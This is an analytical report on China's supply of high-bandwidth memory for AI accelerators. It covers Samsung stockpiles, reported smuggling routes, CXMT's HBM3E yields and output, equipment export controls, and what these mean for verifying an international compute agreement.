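Huawei, Baidu and several Chinese start-ups began stockpiling Samsung's HBM early in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win the makers of Western accelerators as customers, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

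AI Frontiers reports that Washington signalled for nine months that controls on HBM were coming, and that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time. Chinese companies bought another 7 million, about ten times the earlier monthly rate, in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and the compliance date.

Patel and colleagues give the same figure for the last four weeks but count only 11.4 million stacks sold directly by Samsung, 4.4 million of them before the announcement. Another 1.6 million from other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million. AI Frontiers has probably credited Samsung with both the 4.4 million and the 1.6 million, 6 million in total. Both sources also say that the overall supply was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, so they may share an origin, and their agreement adds little confidence.

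Samsung could not have made 7 million stacks from scratch in a month, so most of them must have been finished or well under way when the rule came out. The delay before compliance let Samsung deliver them. Without it, Samsung would have been left with stock made for customers it could no longer serve.

The new rule did not yet restrict these sales, but older American restrictions already applied to Huawei, and SK hynix says it has not supplied the company since 2020. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, who passed the memory to Huawei. A rule based only on who the direct buyer is cannot prevent such resales.

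### From stacks to accelerators

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that each held 16 GB. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei used the memory to build about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those accelerators contain 6.08 million stacks. If one package in five fails, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

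The calculation can be written as:

910Cs still possible = (stockpile × Huawei's share × packaging yield − stacks in finished accelerators) ÷ 8

The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions move it a long way.

| Assumption | 910Cs still possible |
|---|---|
| Base case | 280,000 |
| Packaging yield of 70%, not 80% | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 410,000 |
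| Stockpile of 11.4 million stacks, not 13 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei received all 13 million stacks | 540,000 |
| 653,000 910Cs already built, not 610,000 | 240,000 |

The last row uses the 2025 production forecast from Patel and colleagues. The row above it matters because SemiAnalysis attributed all 13 million stockpiled stacks to Huawei in April 2025 but to China as a whole in its September article.

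Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100. The table's estimates therefore range from about 120,000 to 430,000 H100-equivalents, a gap of about 30 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. That is good enough to show that Huawei cannot rely on the stockpile for long, but too imprecise for an inspector to check a declaration.

The old memory also suits fewer and fewer designs. It was largely HBM2E in stacks of eight dies, and the Ascend 950DT needs memory of at least the HBM3 class. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to put the remaining stacks into more 910Cs and to run out during 2026. After that, the stockpile would consist of finished accelerators, none made under a foundry mandate.

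### Memory attached to simple processors

The American rule for HBM packaged with a processor depends on the processor's performance. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis alleged that companies were using this rule to get memory into China. It named CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, and Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design company. CoAsia allegedly supplied HBM2E to Faraday, which had it packaged beside a cheap logic die and shipped to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Faraday's president said nobody could recover HBM in this way, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

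By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, because the two companies' revenues had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed it. They said smuggling might continue through other sources. In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported the judgement that the breach had been contained, but warned that the incentive to smuggle remained high.

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, reports that the technique is catching on among smugglers. The memory involved is now HBM3E, two generations newer than the memory in the 2025 allegation. TechRadar points out that the account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The account is evidence that the trade exists, but not of its size. Removing the memory ruins many stacks, so fewer reach accelerators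 than leave the suppliers.

A broker told The Information that a stack of HBM3E sold in China for a few hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. In a September Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, three people in the industry said that grey-market HBM usually costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If smugglers could bring in as much memory as Chinese companies wanted, competition should push the price closer to what buyers pay elsewhere. The premium is therefore some indirect evidence that the control is keeping a lot of memory out, although it also makes smuggling more profitable.

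A high price does not stop Huawei's customers from buying. The four stacks of memory in a 950DT would cost $16,000 if smuggled, or 43 per cent of its price of about $37,000. TechRadar calculates that the share would be well over half, but it assumes six to eight stacks.

The exemption for packaged memory applies only where the package's "dominant function" is processing, so whether these exports exploit a loophole or break the rule depends on how that phrase is read. TechRadar argues that it hardly describes a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. If the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, it could prosecute under the existing text. If it considered only whether the processor worked, it would have to add a limit on memory to stop the exports, as it did for finished accelerators in January 2026. When TechRadar wrote, neither the bureau nor the South Korean government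 had commented publicly.

### Reading smuggling from company accounts

Nobody outside the trade has counted smuggled stacks, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It treats revenue above a normal baseline as sales of restricted memory, divides by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80 per cent of the memory to Huawei. For 2025, this gives enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory first and saved the same amount of its stockpile, which raises the number of 910Cs it could build in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. For 2026, the method gives enough smuggled memory for 80,000 950DTs.

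At 128 GB each, 150,000 910Cs hold 19.2 million GB. Adding back the packaging losses and the fifth that went to other companies gives 30 million GB, worth $450 million at $15 per GB. The estimate for 2025 therefore implies that roughly $450 million of two companies' revenue came from smuggling.

The method has several weaknesses:

- Revenue can rise for ordinary reasons. When DRAM prices climb, a distributor that also sells ordinary DRAM reports a jump in revenue without shipping any more of it.
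- The assumed price matters as much as the revenue. At $30 per GB, the same money would buy half the memory.
- If one company sells memory to the other, which then resells it in a package, the same stacks appear in both companies' revenue. Anyone who added the two together would count them twice.
- Smugglers who use private companies leave no monthly filings.

The last weakness also affects the evidence that the trade stopped. Two companies' revenue returned to normal, so they probably stopped selling unusual amounts, but the trade may have moved to firms that publish nothing. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

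### What officials and laboratories have established

American prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases, but the best documented concern finished accelerators and servers rather than loose memory. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a $160 million operation that smuggled Nvidia H100s and H200s to China, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people over servers worth about $2.5 billion. In October they charged the head of a Californian computer company over servers worth more than $300 million. A court may reject these charges.

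The Justice and Commerce Departments said in November that they had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. They also announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, but did not announce any charges against it.

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators put genuine Nvidia labels on dummy servers to fool compliance staff, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Any scheme that relies on visits to chip owners would need inspectors to run the accelerators in a data centre and read their electronic identities, because labels prove very little.

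Engadget reports that American officials believe smugglers have taken more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors into China. Smuggled loose memory would be a more serious problem for a foundry mandate than smuggled accelerators, because a certified accelerator keeps its verification features wherever it ends up.

The closest official figures on memory come from South Korea. Its customs service had found trade violations worth about $560 million by May 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips that companies had exported without permission or with false declarations. The total doesn't show how much of this was HBM, and the rise may partly reflect more inspections.

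The teardown that found Samsung and SK hynix memory in a 910C did not prove smuggling, because the stacks could have come from the stockpile. The manufacturing date stored in each stack could settle some of the uncertainty, because a stack made in 2025 or later must have reached Huawei after the ban. Huawei has told some customers that its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will largely use Korean HBM, and has asked some buyers to find the memory themselves, according to SBS News' *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*. A laboratory could test those reports by reading the dates in a few of the new accelerators.

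### Ten times the domestic supply

Epoch AI also considers an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, and Epoch AI calls that amount implausibly large. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is still about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

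The 11 per cent follows from two other estimates. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei's domestic suppliers provide, so Huawei would match Nvidia's supply if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply. But Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about a ninth of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia uses 44 per cent of the world's HBM, so the smugglers would have to divert roughly 40 per cent of world output.

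The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's bandwidth per gigabyte in 2028 is about 2.9 times Huawei's, so with equal amounts of memory, Huawei would ship about a third as much bandwidth.

The scenario is about whether smuggling could let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. An inspector needs to know whether smuggling could equip one forbidden cluster, which takes far less memory. The table compares the leakage in Epoch AI's estimates with both Nvidia's output and the needs of one such cluster, using Epoch's figure of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia's output in 2026.

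| Source of memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile left for 2026 | 280,000 910Cs | 220,000 | 1.0% | 22 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 150,000 910Cs | 120,000 | 0.5% | 12 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs | 40,000 | 0.2% | 4 |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from 950DTs would take 100,000 memory stacks if one package in five failed. That is less than a thousandth of the memory in the extreme case. The stacks would cost $400 million at the reported black-market price, and a government could afford that.

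Whether a leak of that size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If it only capped the largest training runs, and those needed several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be a minor breach. The same cluster would be a very serious breach of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which starts monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents.

### Notice, standstills and declared stocks

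AI Frontiers recommends that the United States announce future controls with as little warning as possible, even if this means acting before allies have agreed. A government can do that with its own export rules but not with an international agreement, because the talks would take months or years and Chinese chipmakers would know about them from the start.

A standstill during the talks would be more practical. Suppliers would agree to keep selling to uncertified makers, but no faster than before. If sales to China in December 2024 had stayed at the average of the previous nine months, Chinese companies would have received about 670,000 stacks instead of 7 million. The other 6.3 million were enough for about 630,000 910Cs after packaging losses, more than the 610,000 that Huawei had built with the stockpile by the end of 2025. The base period would have to be well before the talks, because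 buyers were already stockpiling in the nine months before December. Suppliers would accept a standstill more easily during a shortage, when other customers want the same stacks, than in a glut like the one Samsung faced in 2024.

An opening declaration should cover loose memory stacks as well as accelerators, and inspectors should check it against the suppliers' shipping records. Samsung's records could cover up to 11.4 million of the stacks China bought, but inspectors would need records from several distributors and other suppliers for the rest.

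Old scrap would be a harder problem. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei lost about 1.5 million stacks in failed packages in 2024 and 2025, enough for about 190,000 910Cs. If it threw the broken packages away, it can't prove that they ever existed, and an honest declaration would look the same as one that hid 1.5 million stacks. The agreement would have to allow for some unprovable losses before its starting date, and rely on other methods, such as satellite images of data centres, to look for accelerators made from stacks falsely declared lost.

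Accounts that stopped at the packaging plant would record a stack as properly used even if someone later removed it. Brokers in China also sell memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*. The register would therefore have to follow each accelerator until an inspector saw it destroyed, and suppliers would have to take back stacks that a customer no longer needed.

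People inside the trade may notice what the accounts miss. AI Frontiers supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in the US Congress that would pay informants out of the penalties collected from smugglers. An international body could offer similar rewards to employees of packaging plants and distributors. One smuggler told The Information that the authorities were more likely to find his route because so many others had copied it, and that he planned to sell most of his stake in his company next year.

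## How much high-bandwidth memory China can make

HBM made in China doesn't pass through foreign suppliers or border checks, so the more of it China can make, the less HBM controls can limit Chinese accelerator production. For now, China's HBM production depends mostly on one company, CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies).

CXMT started in Hefei in 2016 and is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9 per cent of global revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, trace its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents and hired one of its senior engineers, and Hefei's city government kept funding the company through almost a decade of losses.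 CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in large quantities but has found HBM much harder to make.

### From HBM2 to HBM3E

By September 2025 CXMT had produced HBM2, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*. A month later, DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and to finish developing HBM3E in 2027.

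CXMT's plan to make HBM3 slipped. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a South Korean report from 2026 that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and had only enough supplies for sample runs. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the company was struggling to make even eight-die stacks of HBM3 reliably. They thought it might skip HBM3 because customers wanted memory that would still be competitive in 2027.

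At the end of August, *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* in The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. This was risk production, an early run before a manufacturer has fully qualified its process. Tom's Hardware reported that two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were already testing the memory with their processors.

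Reuters published the first detailed account of yields on 28 October 2026 (the date is from Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The Standard carries the full story in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. One expected limited production to start within two months. The other said CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and one with changes meant to raise the yield.

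One of the sources also said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E. Memory like that could fall slightly short of what Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs. The accelerator's four stacks have to deliver 4 TB/s in total, which requires about 7.8 Gb/s per pin, and HBM3's limit is 6.4 Gb/s. Huawei could still use the slower memory, but at 6.4 Gb/s per pin the accelerator would have about 3.3 TB/s, 18 per cent below its rating, and would generate text more slowly.

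Other estimates of CXMT's yield are close to Reuters' range. Wang and colleagues modelled about 25 per cent in June. In September DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* gave 25 to 30 per cent for eight-die HBM3 and reported that about 80 chips in every 100 fail final approval. But all these numbers come from anonymous sources or modelling, and some may share an origin. SK hynix's yield, the benchmark, is also uncertain. In May 2024 an SK hynix executive claimed that the company's HBM3E yield had almost reached 80 per cent, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM3E chip yield hits 80%*. That is higher than the figure Reuters gave two years later, but the ten-point difference is small beside SK hynix's lead of at least 40 points over CXMT.

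### Why so many stacks fail

Wang and colleagues assume that 35 per cent of the DRAM dies for CXMT's eight-die HBM3 pass testing on the wafer and that 70 per cent of the stacks assembled from good dies work. Together these give an overall yield of 24.5 per cent.

For mature DRAM of the same generation, the industry-standard wafer yield is 85 to 90 per cent. HBM dies have lower yields because they are larger and have to meet stricter requirements. Stacking causes further losses because heat can warp or crack the thin dies, bonds can fail, and one bad layer ruins the whole stack.

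Taller stacks fail more often. If 70 per cent of eight-die stacks work and each layer is equally likely to fail, about 95.6 per cent of layers succeed. At that rate, 0.956¹² = 58 per cent of 12-die stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because taller stacks also have thinner dies and more trouble with heat. Epoch AI infers that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 carry 96 GB of memory in four eight-die stacks, rather than the 144 GB of the larger version, partly because CXMT is more likely to manage the shorter stack.

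### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a given number of wafers can equip is:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

The table follows 1,000 wafers through this chain for the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Reuters' figures are overall yields, so the split between die yield and stacking yield is partly an assumption. The 20 per cent column uses Wang and colleagues' stacking yield of 70 per cent, and the 70 per cent column uses a mature die yield of 85 per cent. A different split would change the middle rows but not the result. Both columns use Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80 per cent.

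| Step | Overall yield of 20% | Overall yield of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dies, at 445 per wafer | 445,000 | 445,000 |
| Die yield | 29% | 85% |
| Working dies | 127,000 | 378,000 |
| Stacks assembled, at eight dies each | 15,900 | 47,300 |
| Stacking yield | 70% | 82% |
| Working stacks | 11,100 | 38,900 |
| Accelerators packaged, at four stacks each | 2,780 | 9,730 |
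| Working accelerators, at 80% packaging yield | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| H100-equivalents, at 0.5 each | 1,100 | 3,900 |

The number of dies per wafer is the least certain input. The figure of 445 is for dies with the footprint of an HBM4 stack, and CXMT's may be a different size. The financial firm Macquarie estimates that CXMT's ordinary DRAM process yields about 65 per cent as much memory per wafer as the best in the industry, according to The Korea Times. If the same were true of its HBM, a wafer would hold about 290 dies and every result would fall by about a third. Each stack also needs a base die, which the table assumes is always available. DigiTimes reports that CXMT has passed base-die work to contract manufacturers, including Nexchip in Hefei.

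The other large unknown is how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, out of about 265,000 in total, and expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. The next table shows what a full year at each rate would produce if every stack went into a 950DT.

| HBM wafers a month | 950DTs a year at 20% yield | 950DTs a year at 70% yield | H100-equivalents a year |
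|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 130,000 | 470,000 | 67,000 to 230,000 |
| 30,000 | 800,000 | 2.8 million | 400,000 to 1.4 million |
| 55,000 | 1.5 million | 5.1 million | 730,000 to 2.6 million |
| 100,000 | 2.7 million | 9.3 million | 1.3 million to 4.7 million |

Raising the yield from 20 to 70 per cent multiplies output by 3.5, slightly more than processing 100,000 wafers a month instead of 30,000. China can therefore make up for a poor yield with more wafers, at a high cost. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that China could easily produce tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its DRAM wafer capacity.

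Yield matters much less for a single hidden cluster than for China's total output. At a 20 per cent yield, CXMT would need about 9,000 wafers to equip a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is eight weeks of HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month, or nine days at 30,000. At a 70 per cent yield, it would need 2,600 wafers. Once CXMT reaches even limited volume production, denying Huawei foreign memory would no longer prevent a cluster of that size.

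### Packaging plants, XMC and the queue for memory

CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, at a cost of at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). DigiTimes reported in 2025 that the plant would open by the end of that year, but in November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a target of the end of 2026. The planned capacity is about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a stack, the plant could equip only about 72,000 950DTs a year, which seems very little for the money. "Units" more probably means wafers, since Wang and colleagues also expect CXMT to put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026.

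CXMT also relies on outside packaging companies such as Tongfu, while the three foreign suppliers do most of their packaging themselves. Patel and colleagues report that Tongfu and another Chinese packaging firm, JCET, are building their own capacity to etch vias and stack dies. They conclude that restrictions on CXMT alone would miss important steps, because CXMT can outsource them to a company the restrictions do not name.

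XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is the other candidate. Epoch AI counts it as a supplier and models its HBM output as a tenth of CXMT's, all of it going to Huawei. Tom's Hardware is more doubtful. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, controlled XMC until July 2026.

YMTC does not appear to make HBM either. It is testing ordinary DRAM at about 5,000 wafers a month, with no plans for mass production on that line. In 2025 it was exploring a partnership with CXMT on HBM, to which it would mainly contribute its experience with hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two dies without solder. Fujian Jinhua makes older DRAM, about 90 per cent of it for Huawei. SwaySure, reportedly backed by Huawei, is building a 28 nm production line, but the memory analyst Jim Handy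 doubts that process could make HBM.

Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. Wang and colleagues expect this custom memory to help Huawei close the bandwidth gap, because the memory does not have to follow the JEDEC standard. Custom stacks could also make an inspector's work harder, since Huawei would not have to include the standard's electronic serial number.

Huawei will have to share CXMT's HBM with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 70 per cent in 2027 and 65 per cent in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own accelerators. Alibaba may have an advantage because it owns nearly 4 per cent of CXMT and buys its server memory. On these assumptions, an estimate of Chinese accelerators based on Huawei alone would miss a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and more than a third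 in 2028. The other designers' chips would also lack verification features if an uncertified fab made them.

### Why CXMT might prefer ordinary memory

CXMT earns far more from ordinary DRAM than it could from HBM at normal prices. Wang and colleagues calculate that a CXMT wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as one of HBM, at a higher profit margin. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal told The Korea Times that CXMT cannot yet mass-produce HBM profitably. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. The company planned to spend almost 70 per cent of the money it hoped to raise on DRAM production lines and technology upgrades, and the rest on DRAM research.

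By a rough calculation, CXMT would have to sell HBM for about $1,800 a stack at a 20 per cent yield, or about $500 at a 70 per cent yield, to match its revenue per wafer in the third quarter of 2026. These prices leave out the extra cost of stacking. CXMT's revenue that quarter was $17.8 billion, and its three fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, so it earned about $20,000 per wafer. At a 20 per cent yield, a wafer gives about 11 stacks.

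Smuggled HBM3E reportedly costs about $4,000 a stack in China. If Chinese customers paid CXMT anything close to that, HBM made at a 20 per cent yield could bring in more per wafer than ordinary DRAM, so production could make sense despite the low yield. CXMT's prices to Huawei are not public, though, and its memory is slower than the smuggled kind. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory, a price few customers would accept if they could buy the foreign kind freely.

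The Chinese government can also tell CXMT to make HBM whether or not it is profitable. State funds hold well over 30 per cent of the company. Wang and colleagues include government pressure in their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, so the forecast depends on political decisions as much as on the market.

### The forecasts and the autumn reports

Forecasters have disagreed widely about Chinese HBM, partly because they assume different accelerators and different yields.

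| Forecast | Year covered | Memory | Accelerators it would equip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2026 | 2 million stacks from CXMT | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 2026 | 7 million "dies" | 600,000, comparable to the H100 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs for Huawei |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | 100,000 CXMT wafers a month by year-end | About 1 million H100-equivalents for Huawei |
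| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | 600,000 wafers a month by year-end | 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei |

The forecast of 7 million "dies" is consistent with AI Frontiers' estimate of 600,000 accelerators only if "dies" means stacks. AI Frontiers assumes eight stacks per accelerator and a 70 per cent packaging yield, so 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 accelerators (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8). Seven million individual dies would make only 875,000 eight-die stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

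Even if the 7 million figure counts stacks, it looks much too high for 2026. To make that many at a 20 per cent yield, CXMT would have had to start about 52,000 HBM wafers a month all year, nearly the rate that Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2027. At a 70 per cent yield it would have needed 15,000 a month, but the autumn reports rule out a yield that high. AI Frontiers called its estimate highly uncertain.

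The forecast of 2 million stacks is more modest, but Patel and colleagues seem to allow for no packaging losses, since 2 million stacks at eight per package make exactly 250,000 packages. If one package in five failed, 200,000 would be left. The autumn reports also cast doubt on this forecast, because CXMT was still preparing for limited production in October.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators for 2026 assumes more Chinese memory than was probably available in time. At its packaging yield, those accelerators need 1.2 million stacks. Huawei's share of the wafers is about 77,000 after Epoch AI's allowances for the gradual increase in capacity and the five months of manufacturing. Each wafer would therefore have to produce about 16 working stacks out of a possible 56, a yield of about 28 per cent, which is within Reuters' range. But an accelerator finished by December needs memory from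 wafers started by July, and the first report of even small-scale HBM3E production came at the end of August. In November Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Unless CXMT supplied far more HBM3 than anyone has reported, Huawei received much less than 1.2 million Chinese stacks in time for its 2026 accelerators.

The forecast for 2028 depends on better yields. Epoch AI's extreme smuggling case puts the cost of ten times Huawei's domestic supply at more than $40 billion, at $15 per GB, which implies a domestic supply of about 270 million GB. To produce that much, Huawei's share of CXMT's and XMC's wafers would need a yield of roughly 35 to 45 per cent, assuming 3 GB per die and the same 445 dies per wafer. If CXMT stayed at 20 per cent, Huawei's output would be about half a million H100-equivalents instead of a million. The autumn reports show that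 the yield needs to double, but they do not refute the forecast, because two years is long enough for that to happen.

Epoch AI assumes that by the end of 2030 China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Other estimates put total Chinese DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by then. Scaling Epoch AI's result down to that capacity gives about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. Huawei has not published the specifications of the accelerator in this calculation, the Ascend 980, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate its speed and memory. Epoch AI calls its result one scenario rather than a point estimate.

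In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, but by June 2026 it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT also began making HBM3E about a year earlier than DigiTimes had reported. It has been slower than forecast at producing HBM in quantity, but if it solves its yield problem, it will have plenty of DRAM wafers to convert to HBM.

### Tools for making HBM

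CXMT's yields and output depend partly on which machines it can buy. The table lists steps in stacking dies, the leading suppliers of the machines for each step and the machines' status under export controls, according to Epoch AI. The layers of current HBM are joined with solder, so the two kinds of direct copper bonding matter mainly for later generations.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Export-controlled |
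|---|---|---|
| Etching vias through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining and filling the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
| Attaching wafers to carriers for thinning | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding whole wafers directly | EV Group | No |
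| Bonding single dies directly (hybrid bonding) | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The first row is split because the United States exempted companies in Japan, the Netherlands and other allied countries. Lam Research is American and needs a licence, while Tokyo Electron can keep selling machines for the same step. Patel and colleagues report that allied governments often match American controls about six months late or not at all. Chinese companies place rush orders during the delay. Japan and the Netherlands also lack matching controls on re-export, so a restricted machine can reach China through another country.

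AI Frontiers reports that Japanese law gives the government less power than American law does to restrict sales to a particular company. An agreement to limit Chinese HBM by restricting the machines used to make it would therefore need Japan and the Netherlands as much as restricting the memory itself would need South Korea.

CXMT has avoided the strictest American control, the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 companies to the list in December 2024 but left CXMT out. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying for Tokyo Electron, which earns 45 per cent of its revenue in China. The bureau was reportedly considering adding CXMT in May 2025 but seems to have shelved the idea during trade talks. As of February 2026, CXMT was only on a narrower list, which bars the Department of War from doing business with it. CXMT had expected to be put on the Entity List and,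 according to Patel and colleagues, stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024.

CXMT cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) concludes that the DRAM process CXMT used in 2025 was good enough for HBM up to HBM3. Micron made two further generations of DRAM with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing fine patterns in several steps, and CXMT could probably do the same. After that, Zakaria expects progress to stall, which would put HBM4E and later generations out of reach. CXMT said in October 2026 that its next process had entered mass production, which is in line with his forecast.

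This limit does little to support a foundry mandate, because it restricts only which generation of memory China can make, and Huawei's 950DT already works with HBM3-class memory. EUV machines would also raise yields on the most advanced processes, by 3 to 5 per cent according to estimates Zakaria cites, but that is a small part of the gap between CXMT and SK hynix.

Chinese toolmakers can already supply machines for some of the controlled steps. The vias in HBM are 3 to 5 microns wide and less than 100 microns deep. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, advertises one that cuts vias as narrow as 1 micron and several hundred microns deep. Zakaria concludes that etching vias will not hold CXMT back, though he warns that Chinese specifications may be exaggerated. He may have been too optimistic, because DonanımHaber reports that the vias are one of CXMT's main sources of defects, and a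 machine can meet its specification and still produce too many faulty dies.

Other substitutes are less developed. Zakaria estimated in 2025 that China made about 15 per cent of the advanced etching machines it needed and 5 to 10 per cent of the deposition machines, which lay down thin films. AMEC booked record orders in the first nine months of 2026, about 60 per cent of them from memory companies. Khawaja told The Korea Times that Chinese toolmakers still face "patent walls", long testing periods and demands for stability that new machines rarely meet.

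CXMT can also work around some restrictions with older equipment. The United States restricts the bonding machines that the South Korean company Hanmi makes for HBM3, but Patel and colleagues consider these machines less important because older bonders can run more slowly at little extra cost.

AI Frontiers calls for new controls on hybrid bonders, plasma dicing machines and the instruments that check alignment. Sales suggest that Chinese buyers are purchasing equipment before any such controls take effect. China's share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Not all of those machines went into memory, since Huawei also plans to stack logic dies. Controls on hybrid bonding would restrict taller future stacks but have little effect on CXMT's HBM3E.

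### Do the controls delay or hasten Chinese production?

Patel and colleagues argue that export controls have slowed China, citing trade talks in which Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM restrictions but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. China would have less reason to ask if it expected to make enough memory soon. Epoch AI also judges that the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive. The missed dates for HBM3 and the Shanghai plant fit this view, but new factories often open late for other reasons.

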